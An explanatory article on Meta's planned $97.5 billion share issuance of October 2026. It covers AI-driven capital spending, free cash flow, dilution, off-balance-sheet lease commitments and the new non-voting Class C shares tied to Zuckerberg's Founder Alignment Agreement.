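# Meta's $98 billion share issuance of October 2026

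## What Meta is selling and the financial terms involved

In October 2026 Meta Platforms set out a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion, which news outlets often round to $98 billion, by selling new shares to help pay for data centers, chips and models for artificial intelligence (AI). On 26 October Meta (2026) announced the pricing of two offerings, one of common stock and one of preferred stock that later converts into common stock. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026), the common stock came to $25 billion, at $625 a share. The preferred stock, which Meta sold as 250 million fractions at $50 each, adds $12.5 billion, bringing the total to $37.5 billion. Meta proposes to raise the other $60 billion by gradually selling a new class of non-voting shares, starting no earlier than the first quarter of 2027. IANS's *Meta outlines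 $95 billion AI financing plan* (2026) reports that Meta had not entered into any agreement for that programme when it announced the idea.

Meta has not yet received even the full $37.5 billion. The $25 billion of common stock depends on forward sale agreements, under which banks sell borrowed shares now and Meta delivers new ones for cash later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) put the expected proceeds at about $24.9 billion, with settlement due by 19 November 2027. Headlines from the first day give a total of $95 billion because Meta enlarged the common stock offering by $2.5 billion later, when it set the price. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, pointed out that Meta had issued no new stock since 2013, apart from the shares it pays to employees.

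Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September. Meta is selling the shares to fund data centres, cloud computing power and other infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (2026). It uses this equipment to train and run AI models such as Muse Wonder, which it launched in 2026. When Meta (2026) reported its third-quarter results, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

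Buyers of the shares get a claim on the whole company, including both its advertising business and its AI spending. They have no guarantee that their money will go into a data center. When Meta launched the offerings, it committed the proceeds of the preferred stock only to "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that covers almost anything a company does.

### Three ways to pay for a data center

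A company can pay for a large investment with its own cash. It then avoids paying interest or issuing new shares, but it can't use that money to earn interest, pay dividends or buy back its own shares. Meta spent $26.26 billion buying back Class A shares as recently as 2025, whereas it is now issuing shares.

It can also borrow, usually by selling bonds. It must then pay interest every year and repay the money on a fixed date, whether or not the investment works. But lenders have no claim on any profit beyond the interest, so if the data center is very profitable, the existing shareholders keep the gains.

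A company can also sell new shares, which is called raising equity. It doesn't have to repay the money, even if the investment fails, and it can cut its dividend in a bad year without defaulting. But each new share carries a claim on the company's profits for as long as the share exists, so existing shareholders give up part of the gains if the investment succeeds.

Meta held about $82 billion in cash and securities when it announced the sale, so it was in no immediate danger of running out. Data center spending appears in different parts of a company's accounts at different times, which helps explain why Meta might still raise money from shareholders.

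### How a data center becomes an expense

An operating expense is a cost of running the business in the current period, such as salaries or electricity, and it lowers profit immediately. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers. Meta's capex figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit.

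Two measures of cash go with this distinction. Operating cash flow is the cash that the business generates from its ordinary activity: what customers pay in, minus what the company pays out to suppliers, staff, tax authorities and so on. Free cash flow is what remains after capex:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capex

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $34.91 billion on equipment and buildings (capex) and had free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion, which implies that its operations generated about $32.8 billion.

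When a company buys servers, it deducts their cost from profit over the years it expects to use them. The purchase does not lower profit that day, because the company has swapped cash for an asset of the same value. Each year's share of the cost is called depreciation, and it counts as an operating expense even though no cash leaves the company that year.

Take an invented firm that collects $20 billion a year from customers and spends $12 billion a year on running costs, leaving $8 billion. On the last day of year 1 it buys $10 billion of servers with an expected life of five years. Depreciation is then $2 billion a year for five years. Ignoring tax, and supposing that the servers bring in no extra sales, the accounts look like this:

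| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| Each of years 2 to 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Six-year total | 48 | 10 | 38 | 10 | 38 |

Free cash flow and profit both total $38 billion over six years and differ only in timing. The full cost of the purchase reduces free cash flow in the year it is made, while profit is unaffected that year and lower for the next five.

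If the firm buys another $10 billion of servers at the end of every year, its free cash flow is minus $2 billion each year from the start. Profit falls more slowly, from $8 billion to 6, 4, 2 and 0, and reaches minus $2 billion in year 6, when five batches of servers are depreciating at once. Only new revenue from the servers can prevent this. So a company whose capex is growing fast will usually report profits that look healthier than its free cash flow, because some of this year's spending will reduce profit only in later years. Meta expected capex of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, and most of it will lower reported profit in 2027 and later.

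The proceeds from the share sale count as financing, so they are not included in revenue, operating cash flow or free cash flow. Meta could collect the full $97.5 billion and still report negative free cash flow, though it would have the cash to cover the shortfall.

### Dilution, and when it hurts

Dilution is the fall in an existing shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. For example, if a company has 100 shares, an investor with 10 of them owns 10%. If the company then sells 6 new shares to other people, the investor owns 10 of 106 shares, or 9.4%.

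The effect on the investor depends on what the firm gets for the shares and what it does with the money. Suppose the firm earns $100 a year and its shares trade at $10. Before the sale, the investor's portion of the profit is $10. The firm sells the 6 new shares for $60 and invests the money. If profit then rises to $110, the investor's portion is $10.38 a year, more than before. If profit rises only to $103, it is $9.72, which is less. The investor gains only if profit rises above $106, because profit has to grow by a larger percentage than the number of shares.

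The $60 therefore has to earn more than $6 a year, a return of 10%. The required return depends heavily on the share price. If the same shares traded at $20, the firm could raise $60 by selling only 3 of them, and an extra $3 of profit, a 5% return, would be enough. A company whose shares are expensive relative to its profits sells a smaller stake for each dollar it raises. This gives it a reason to sell shares while investors are optimistic, so buyers have reason to wonder why it is selling.

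If the firm had instead borrowed the $60 at 5%, it would owe $3 a year in interest and still have 100 shares. If the investment added $10 to profit, $107 would remain after interest and the investor's portion would be $10.70, compared with $10.38 under the share sale. If the investment added nothing, the investor's portion would be $9.70 with debt and $9.43 with new shares. Debt gives the investor more of the yearly profit in both cases, but in the second the firm still owes the $60, whereas the buyers of new shares have no right to their money back and have absorbed part of the loss. The argument for equity is that it provides this protection, and that lenders become more cautious and charge higher interest as a company's debts grow.

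The round numbers in this example are close to Meta's own. Meta's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares as of 24 April 2026. At the October price of $625, those 2.54 billion shares would be worth about $1.59 trillion, and $97.5 billion is roughly 6% of that. The 40 million shares of common stock that Meta priced in October are about 1.6% of the April total. The 6% is an estimate because nobody knows at what prices Meta would sell the remaining $60 billion, or whether it will sell all of it.

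New shares dilute the old ones as soon as Meta issues them, but a data center earns nothing until it is running and someone pays for what it produces, either directly or through better advertising. Shareholders looking at the same figures can therefore disagree about the sale, depending on whether they judge it by next year's profit per share or by profit in 2030.

### One vote or ten

At Meta, a shareholder's percentage of the profits can differ greatly from their percentage of the votes. Before October 2026, the company had two classes of common stock. Class A shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange and carry one vote each. Class B shares, which Zuckerberg and a small number of other insiders hold, carry ten votes each. The two classes are alike financially. In February, Meta (2026) declared the same quarterly dividend of $0.525 a share on both.

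In April, Class B made up 13.5% of Meta's shares but carried 61% of the votes, about 3.42 billion against 2.20 billion for Class A, because each Class B share has ten votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls nearly all of the Class B votes. Gioino (2026) reported the two percentages in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, gives a slightly lower voting share, 56.1% on 20 October 2026, because it counts only the 315,826,951 Class B shares held by seven Chan Zuckerberg family holding companies.

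Either figure is a majority, which is enough to decide most shareholder votes. On 20 October those seven companies approved the creation of the non-voting Class C shares by signing a written consent. Meta held no shareholder meeting and asked no other holder to vote.

Such a majority can shrink in two ways. When an insider sells a Class B share, it generally converts to a Class A share and loses nine of its ten votes. When Meta issues new Class A shares, the total number of votes grows while the number of Class B votes stays the same. Based on the April share counts, the Class B portion of the vote will fall only from 60.9% to about 60.5% once Meta delivers the 40 million Class A shares from the October offering.

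### The documents behind a share sale

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, and give buyers a prospectus, which describes the company and the securities. Large companies split the prospectus into two documents. They file a general base prospectus in advance to cover sales they may make over the next few years. For each sale, they add a prospectus supplement with the terms and risks of that offering.

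The company usually files the supplement in two versions. Meta's *Prospectus Supplement* (2023), for a bond issue, is an example of the early version. It has blanks for the amounts and interest rates, and a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Investors read this version while the banks collect orders. After the company and the banks agree on a price, the company files a final version with the blanks filled in.

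Both the supplement and a company's regular reports contain risk factors, which are passages where the company warns investors of something that could damage its business or the value of its shares. Companies also use these warnings to qualify their forecasts. When Meta (2026) announced its second-quarter results, it referred readers to the "Risk Factors" in its quarterly report for what might make its actual results differ from its predictions.

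American law lets investors sue over an offering if the documents left out something important, so a company's lawyers have little reason to omit any risk. The risk factors therefore list likely and remote events together, mostly without probabilities, and the mention of a risk is weak evidence that the company expects it to happen. A warning that is new or more specific than in the last filing is better evidence, because someone at the company decided that the old wording no longer covered the situation.

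## How AI spending outgrew Meta's cash, 2022 to October 2026

Meta sold its first bonds in August 2022, raising $10 billion. Business Standard noted that month that Meta had been the only giant technology company with no debt. Its free cash flow was shrinking as it spent on the metaverse, the virtual worlds after which it had renamed itself in 2021. Meta said it might use the money for capital expenditure, share buybacks, acquisitions or investments. It sold more bonds in 2023 and 2024, and by the end of 2024 it owed $28.8 billion.

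Meta could have paid for its data centers without that money. Its operations generated far more cash than it spent on capex in every year from 2022 to 2025, as the figures below from its results announcements show.

| $ billion, rounded | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Long-term debt at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50.5 | 32.0 | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| 2023 | 71.1 | 28.1 | 43.0 | 18.4 |
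| 2024 | 91.3 | 39.2 | 52.1 | 28.8 |
| 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 58.7 |
| January to September 2026 | 96.9 | 85.8 | 11.1 | 80.9 |

Meta's operating cash flow more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, but from 2023 onward its capital expenditure grew faster. It equaled 40% of operating cash flow in 2023, 62% in 2025 and 89% in the first nine months of 2026. In those nine months, Meta's capital expenditure was $13.6 billion more than in all of 2025.

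Free cash flow is measured before payments to shareholders. In 2025 Meta spent $26.26 billion on buybacks and $5.32 billion on dividends, together 72% of its free cash flow. All but $3.16 billion of the buybacks took place in the first half of the year. Meta (2025) reported that remainder in the third quarter, and there were none in the fourth. Meta (2026) reported $1.35 billion of dividends and no buybacks for the first quarter of 2026, and the second quarter was the same. Existing shareholders were therefore helping to pay for the AI build-out about a year before Meta offered new shares, because the company had stopped using spare cash to buy back theirs.

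### Sixty billion dollars in a month

In late October 2025 Meta forecast "notably larger" capital spending for 2026, and a day later it returned to the bond market. Reuters' *Meta seeks at least $25 billion from bond offering, Bloomberg reports* described a six-part sale of bonds lasting from five to 40 years. Meta was offering about 1.4 percentage points more interest on the 40-year bonds than the US government pays on comparable debt. It borrowed $30 billion, more than its entire existing debt. Its shares fell about 10.5% in premarket trading on the day of the offering, though investors were also reacting to the spending forecast.

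The bonds were half of what Meta raised that month. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) put the total at about $60 billion and reported that the other half would not appear on Meta's balance sheet as debt. That half paid for Hyperion, a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

Meta is building Hyperion through a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. The partners expected the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion. The bank Morgan Stanley arranged the financing. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this project. Meta will rent the finished campus from the joint venture.

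Meta borrowed again in 2026, and its long-term debt rose by about $25 billion in the first half of the year, to $83.66 billion at the end of June. It fell to $80.92 billion by the end of September, probably because of an accounting rule rather than repayment. Debt due within a year no longer counts as long-term, and about $2.75 billion of the 2022 bonds mature in August 2027.

### How an obligation stays off the balance sheet

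A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and owes on a particular day, including all the assets and debts of any business it controls. Meta does not treat the Hyperion joint venture as a business it controls, so its balance sheet shows the value of its 20% stake but not the money owed to the project's lenders.

Meta has also promised to pay rent. Large tenants often sign a lease years before the building is ready, but accounting rules put the lease on the balance sheet only when the landlord hands the building over. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares such a tenant to a family that has agreed to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. A bank considering the family for a loan would not treat that promise like a mortgage.

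A lease can be counted as different amounts, depending on who counts it and when. Suppose a company signs a ten-year lease at $100 million a year on a data center that will open in two years. It discloses in the notes to its accounts that it has promised to pay $1 billion, but it records no debt on its balance sheet until the data center opens. The debt it then records is less than $1 billion, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. At an interest rate of 5%, the ten payments are worth about $772 million.

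The length of the lease affects the figure too. Meta's first lease term at Hyperion is only four years, with options to extend, although the buildings should last for decades. The company has to count the rent for later years only if it is reasonably certain to stay. Few investors would put up $27 billion for four years' rent, so Meta also gave the joint venture a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much of its value, it may have to make up part of the loss. The short lease therefore gives Meta some freedom to leave if it needs less computing power, but leaving could be expensive. Such terms have become common. Moody's (2026), the credit rating agency, found that AI was shortening data center leases, which usually run 10 to 15 years, and that tenants often gave landlords large guarantees that did not appear on their balance sheets.

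Purchase contracts are simpler. If Meta orders servers for delivery next year, it owes the supplier nothing until they arrive, so the balance sheet does not show the order. When they arrive, Meta records both the servers and the bill.

None of this breaks the rules. Journalists often call these obligations "hidden", which is a little unfair because companies often disclose them in the notes to their quarterly accounts (Fortune, 2026). But an investor who looks only at the debt on Meta's balance sheet will miss most of what the company has promised to pay.

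### From $420 billion to $825 billion

In July 2026, Nikkei's *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* put Meta's "hidden debt" from these promises at about $420 billion. In October, news outlets reported that Meta had about $825 billion of future spending commitments. Most of the difference is actual growth in the commitments.

Nikkei published its figure just before the big technology companies reported second-quarter results, so it used accounts for the end of March. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to those accounts, lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.67 billion of contracts that Meta could not cancel, for a total of $420.55 billion.

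The October total comes from Meta's accounts for the end of September. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), broke it down into $355.7 billion of leases, $454.5 billion of contracts and up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing that Meta might have to buy over five years. Meta will owe less for the cloud computing if the provider can sell the capacity to someone else. The March accounts also included this conditional purchase, but the $420 billion figure doesn't include it.

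For the end of June, Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026) gives the figures on the same basis as the other two dates:

| $ billion | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Contracts that Meta cannot cancel | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Total | 420.6 | 628.3 | 810.2 |

Counted on the same basis, Meta's commitments rose by about $390 billion, or 93%, in six months. The conditional cloud purchase accounts for the other $15 billion or so of the gap between the two headline figures. A third figure, of almost $700 billion, appeared at the end of July and includes the June total plus about $68 billion of data center leases that Meta signed in July.

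The leases have grown especially fast. According to the data site OpenCapital, Meta's leases that had not yet begun totaled $58.14 billion in September 2025 and about six times that a year later.

Adding the $810 billion to Meta's bonds and calling the sum its debt would be a mistake, because Meta gets something in return for each payment, such as the use of a building or a delivery of servers, whereas it has already received and spent the money from its bonds. The contracts also cover more than AI, including the manufacture of virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. The lease figure adds up payments over many years without discounting later ones to their present value. MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns* made this objection to a similar comparison in the Wall Street Journal, citing an estimate that leases already on the companies' balance sheets were worth about 20%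 less than the sum of their payments. By that rough rule, Meta's $355.7 billion of future leases would be worth about $285 billion.

On the other hand, the total may be too low. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), reported that Meta called its contract figure conservative, because some agreements have variable prices and it discloses only the minimum it is sure to pay. The March note also mentions long-term agreements to buy renewable energy that set no minimum volume and so do not specify how much Meta will spend.

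The commitments also do not guarantee that Meta will have working computers by a given date. BTW Media observes that a lease does not connect a building to the electricity grid. The equipment may arrive late, and Meta has to choose sites years before it knows how much power and cooling its future servers will need.

The payment dates matter more than the total in explaining why Meta wanted cash. In March, $47.65 billion of the contracts was due in 2027. That amount rose to $81.7 billion by June and $121.4 billion by September, according to 金融界. Rent on new leases will add to it.

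### Alphabet sells shares first

In June 2026, news emerged that Meta was considering a share sale. Its latest results at the time showed free cash flow of $12.39 billion for the first quarter. Meta first reported a shortfall four months later, so the shortfall cannot have prompted the idea. By June, however, its commitments had already passed $420 billion.

The same month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its share offerings to a total of $84.75 billion, showing that investors would buy new shares on this scale from a company that was already very rich. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) compares that total with Meta's plan. Alphabet's obligations had risen similarly. Axios reports that its purchase commitments had reached $707 billion, up from $72.5 billion in 2025.

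Alphabet's success made a share sale by Meta look less like a sign of distress, but it was weaker evidence of how investors would value Meta's spending, because the two companies earn money from data centers differently. Alphabet rents computing power to other businesses, so it can earn income directly from new capacity. Meta uses most of its capacity itself and has to recover the cost mainly through advertising. When investors asked in July whether Meta would build a cloud business, Zuckerberg gave no specific plans, according to 凤凰网.

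### The results of 21 October 2026

Meta published its third-quarter results five days before it launched the share sale. Revenue was $64.60 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, while costs rose 68% to $51.61 billion. That left an operating profit of $12.99 billion, down 37%, and the operating margin fell from 40% of revenue to 20%.

Most of that fall came from a legal charge rather than AI spending. Meta's costs included a one-off charge of $9.89 billion for an agreement it reached in August with 52 state and territorial attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. That is a margin of about 35%. The charge therefore explains roughly three quarters of the drop in the margin and almost half of the rise in costs.

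The rest of the increase has more to do with AI. According to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026), the cost of revenue, which includes running data centers, rose 45% to $13.37 billion, and research and development rose 32% to $20.05 billion. Together they were about $9 billion higher than a year earlier, and both grew faster than revenue.

Net profit rose from $2.7 billion to $9.86 billion, but only because a large tax charge had reduced the 2025 figure.

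The cash figures give a clearer view of the AI spending, because the settlement hardly affects them yet. Meta will pay most of it in installments over ten years. Operating cash flow was $32.79 billion, about 9% more than a year earlier. Capex was $34.91 billion, about 80% more. In billions of dollars:

free cash flow = 32.79 − 34.91 = −2.12

It was Meta's first shortfall in more than a decade, according to Almazora. A year earlier, free cash flow had been $10.62 billion.

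The shortfall is small for a company of Meta's size, but it developed quickly during 2026. Over three quarters, operating cash flow barely changed, going from $32.23 billion to $31.86 billion to $32.79 billion. Capex rose from $19.84 billion to $31.08 billion to $34.91 billion over the same period, eliminating the surplus.

Meta also raised the bottom of its 2026 capex forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion. It had spent $85.83 billion by the end of September, so meeting the forecast would take another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months of the year. Cash from operations usually rises in that quarter, when advertisers spend more for the holidays. It rose by about $6 billion in 2025, and a similar increase in 2026 would bring it to about $39 billion. That would leave a shortfall of $10 billion to $20 billion, much larger than the $2 billion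 gap that made headlines in October.

Meta has not given a capex figure for 2027. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that the company expected high levels of investment to continue after 2026. An analyst had asked about 2027 in April, and Bleeker (2026) took the answers from Zuckerberg and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, as a hint that spending would rise again. Li said computing power would be "even more central". She also expects Meta's AI businesses to begin adding revenue in 2027, though she did not say how much.

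### Why sell shares with $82 billion in hand?

At the end of September Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly. That would cover a $2 billion shortfall for many years, but it would not last long if Meta kept spending at the rate its forecast implies for the end of 2026.

Four quarters at that rate would bring capex to roughly $200 billion to $240 billion. Meta's operations generated $133 billion in the 12 months to September. If that amount did not grow, the gap would be between $64 billion and $104 billion a year, enough to use up most or all of Meta's cash. This is an illustration, since Meta has set no budget for 2027 and its cash from operations will probably grow. But it helps explain the size of the $97.5 billion plan, which is far larger than a $2 billion shortfall would require.

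Meta also borrowed much of the $82.45 billion, which limits how much protection it provides. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the company's cash and securities rose by $38 billion, from $44.45 billion, while its long-term debt rose by about $52 billion, to $80.92 billion. Subtracting that debt from the cash and securities leaves about $1.5 billion. Many of the bonds are not due for decades, so Meta is free to spend the money, but it would then have less to set against its debt.

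In the first quarter of 2026, Meta had to set aside $5 billion under a purchase agreement, and it cannot use that money for anything else until it has made the purchases. It also faces large legal costs. On the day of its third-quarter results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay a $25 billion penalty in a privacy case. Meta plans to appeal. During the appeal, it may have to put up a bond or other collateral, and Rijo (2026) calculates in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that interest on the penalty would come to about $3.75 billion a year. The settlement over teenagers' mental health could cost up to $18.59 billion, although about $5.3 billion of that depends on conditions that may never apply.

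Meta will pay for most of its leases out of future revenue, because some will not begin until 2036 and some will last for 30 years. Its cash equals only about a tenth of its $810 billion of commitments, but that comparison therefore overstates the problem. A better test is the $121.4 billion of contract payments due in 2027, which is nearly as much as Meta's operations generated in the past 12 months. The two figures overlap, because Meta deducts cloud computing payments before calculating operating cash flow, whereas payments for servers are capex. Even so, Meta cannot meet those bills, pay rent on new data centers and keep building its own without much higher revenue or outside money.

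Meta could have borrowed that money. Its long-term debt equals only about seven months of its operating cash flow, and lenders had bought $30 billion of its bonds in a single sale. Borrowing would also have avoided diluting existing shareholders. Meta probably chose shares because it expects to need lenders repeatedly in the future and wants to borrow from them cheaply.

Companies with lower credit ratings generally pay more interest. In February 2026 Moody's rated Meta Aa3, the fourth-highest grade on its scale. That was one step below Alphabet and well above the software company Oracle, which had the second-lowest investment-grade rating and was at risk of a downgrade. Moody's counts leases as debt once they begin, so Meta's debt by that measure will rise sharply over the next few years even if the company never sells another bond. By the rough estimate above, the leases it has already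 signed could add about $285 billion, three and a half times its present long-term debt.

A weaker rating would make bonds more expensive to issue and could make the leases harder to arrange. The investors behind a project such as Hyperion rely on Meta's promise to cover some of their losses, and that promise depends on Meta's ability to pay. Money from shareholders strengthens the promise without adding to the debt. Meta described equity as one part of a mix that also includes operating cash flow, "investment-grade debt" and partnerships, according to Almazora. So the share sale probably makes room for more borrowing later rather than replacing it.

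Meta could also have spent less. It cut jobs in May 2026, paying $1.18 billion in severance, and said in October that it would move investment away from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality division. These savings are small compared with its spending on data centers, and the contracts it has already signed limit how much it can slow spending in 2027. It could have committed to less, but its commitments nearly doubled in the two quarters before the share sale.

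The timing of the sale fits this explanation better than a shortage of cash. Meta does not have to collect the $25 billion from its common stock until November 2027, and it cannot begin selling the $60 billion of non-voting shares before January. A company struggling to pay its bills in October 2026 would have wanted the money sooner.

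## The new non-voting shares and the agreement with Mark Zuckerberg

Meta hopes to start selling non-voting shares in 2027, in its second attempt to introduce them. In April 2016 the company, then called Facebook, proposed a publicly traded class of these shares. Its general counsel gave the board's reasons in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (Stretch, 2016). The directors credited much of Facebook's success to Zuckerberg and thought its future depended on his continued leadership. He had promised a few months earlier to give away almost all his shares, and the new class would have let him donate stock while keeping his votes (Fortune, 2016). The proposal would also have let him keep control during a two-year absence in a government job.

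Shareholders had already sued by 29 April, according to Reuters' *Facebook Hit With Lawsuit Over Plan To Issue New Stock* (2016). Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial, so the court never ruled on whether it was fair to other shareholders. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so far that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more.

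Meta returned to the idea after it changed how it used its cash. For years it had bought back Class A shares, which removed other shareholders' votes. These purchases helped raise Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Meta had stopped the buybacks by late 2025, when it decided it needed outside money for AI. Without buybacks, any new voting shares for employees or investors would slowly reduce his share of the votes. At about the same time, a proposed California tax on billionaires meant he might have to sell some of his stock.

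### The negotiations and the written consent

When a company makes a deal with its controlling shareholder, the board often has a committee of directors with no stake in the outcome negotiate it. Meta's special committee consisted of Robert Kimmitt, lead independent director; Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed a friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not impair his judgment.

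On 8 July 2026 Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the tax could force him to sell shares, and noted that he had taken a salary of $1 a year since 2013. *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 3 August Zuckerberg's lawyers asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received.

That month he also asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). Class C shares carry no votes, so the ratio determines how much of his holding Zuckerberg can sell without losing votes. His request would have put about 95% of the holding's value (20 parts in 21) in Class C shares, compared with half under the final deal, which gives one Class C share for each voting share.

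The committee called the request "excessive". It offered a dividend of non-voting stock that Meta would pay only if the tax became law, and only in the amount Zuckerberg needed to cover his bill. According to Gioino's report on Meta's account of the talks, Zuckerberg objected that he would have to negotiate again if another state or country proposed a similar tax. On 26 August he also questioned why the committee wanted to preserve the existing ratio of his votes to his ownership, since founders of other companies kept control with relatively small stakes.

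On 6 September, Zuckerberg told the committee that he would need to start taking steps by mid-September to become a resident of another state by mid-October. At a board dinner three days later, he said he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale on 13 September. The two sides agreed on terms on 14 September. According to Gerut, the committee had at one point discussed resigning.

On 19 October, Meta's board approved a change to the company's charter, which defines its classes of shares, on the unanimous recommendation of the committee. The seven Chan Zuckerberg family companies, with about 56.1% of the votes, gave their written consent on 20 October. Zuckerberg and Meta signed the Founder Alignment Agreement the same day. The public learned of the deal on 21 October, when Meta also published its quarterly results. Meta told its remaining shareholders that the law and the charter required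 no other approval.

### One new share for every old one

The new charter takes effect on 19 January 2027. Meta must then pay a dividend of one Class C share for each Class A and Class B share within five business days, by 26 January.

Riley (2026), in *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, compares the dividend to a two-for-one stock split. In an ordinary split, an investor with one $625 share ends up with two shares worth about $312.50 each, and the total value of the company and of the investor's holding stays the same. Meta's dividend should have much the same effect on prices, but the second share will have no vote. The investor's percentage of the votes will not change when the dividend is paid, because nobody gains or loses a voting share.

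Once investors can trade the two kinds of share separately, they may pay less for the one without a vote. Meta wants to keep this discount small, and giving Class C shares to everyone at once helps because more than 2.5 billion of them will be available to trade from the start. If Meta had created the class with one small sale, buyers might have asked for a lower price because the shares would have been hard to resell.

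Meta said the change lets it use Class C shares to raise money, pay employees and buy other businesses without reducing anyone's share of the votes. It also changed its employee stock plan so it can pay staff in either Class A or Class C shares. The board argued that Zuckerberg's stake already gave him reason to act in shareholders' interests, so the company could avoid the cost of a pay package.

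Most of these benefits go to both Meta and Zuckerberg, so it is hard to tell whose preferences the capital structure reflects. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, emphasized that Zuckerberg could use new shares to pay for acquisitions and recruit AI researchers while keeping control. Ordinary shareholders can also gain from those uses, but Meta could already have paid for them with Class A shares. Using Class C shares also preserves existing holders' percentages of the vote, which is worth much more to a holder with a majority than to one with a thousandth of a percent.

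### The Founder Alignment Agreement

The Founder Alignment Agreement restricts Zuckerberg's sales of his Class C shares. Without it, he could have sold them all in January and kept all his votes. The agreement also covers his family companies and certain people or organizations to which he transfers shares. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing that companies use to announce important events, describes the terms.

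Suppose Zuckerberg had 100 Class B shares, which carry 1,000 votes. In January he would receive 100 Class C shares. He could sell 20 of these immediately and keep all 1,000 votes.

The other 80 would fall under the Stapling Condition. For each one he sold, he would also have to sell one voting share, or convert one Class B share into a Class A share, within two business days of the sale's settlement. If he sold 10 of the restricted Class C shares and converted 10 Class B shares, he would lose 90 votes, because each converted share would go from ten votes to one. If he sold the 10 Class B shares instead of converting them, he would lose 100 votes but raise about twice as much money.

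If Zuckerberg sells the shares in pairs, he loses as many votes as he would have lost by selling Class B shares before the dividend. Each old share will become one Class B share and one Class C share, so selling a pair is economically the same as selling an old share. The Stapling Condition therefore keeps his votes tied to his economic stake, as before, for the 80 restricted shares, but the agreement does not do this for the 20 free ones.

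The agreement then releases 2.5% of the Class C shares Zuckerberg originally received, or 2.5 of the 100, at the end of each full calendar quarter. To qualify, he must have worked full-time throughout the quarter, either on Meta's executive team or as executive chair of the board. If he does not qualify, the release is delayed but he loses no shares. At this rate, releasing 80 shares takes 32 quarters, or eight years. The first full quarter after the dividend runs from April to June 2027, so the last restriction can end no earlier than 31 March 2035.

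| If he stays in a qualifying role | Free Class C shares | Restricted Class C shares | Part of his original holding he could sell without losing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the January 2027 dividend | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| 30 June 2027 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 11.25% |
| 31 March 2031 | 60 | 40 | 30% |
| 31 March 2035 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The free and restricted columns show totals before any sales. The last column assumes that a Class C share is worth as much as a voting share.

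The portion of Zuckerberg's Class C shares that he can sell without giving up votes grows every quarter and could reach 60 out of every 100 by April 2031. Meta emphasizes that he generally cannot sell most of these shares without giving up votes, which is true in 2027 but may no longer be true by then. The agreement gives him less freedom than an unrestricted dividend would, but more than he had before, when he lost votes with every Class B share he sold.

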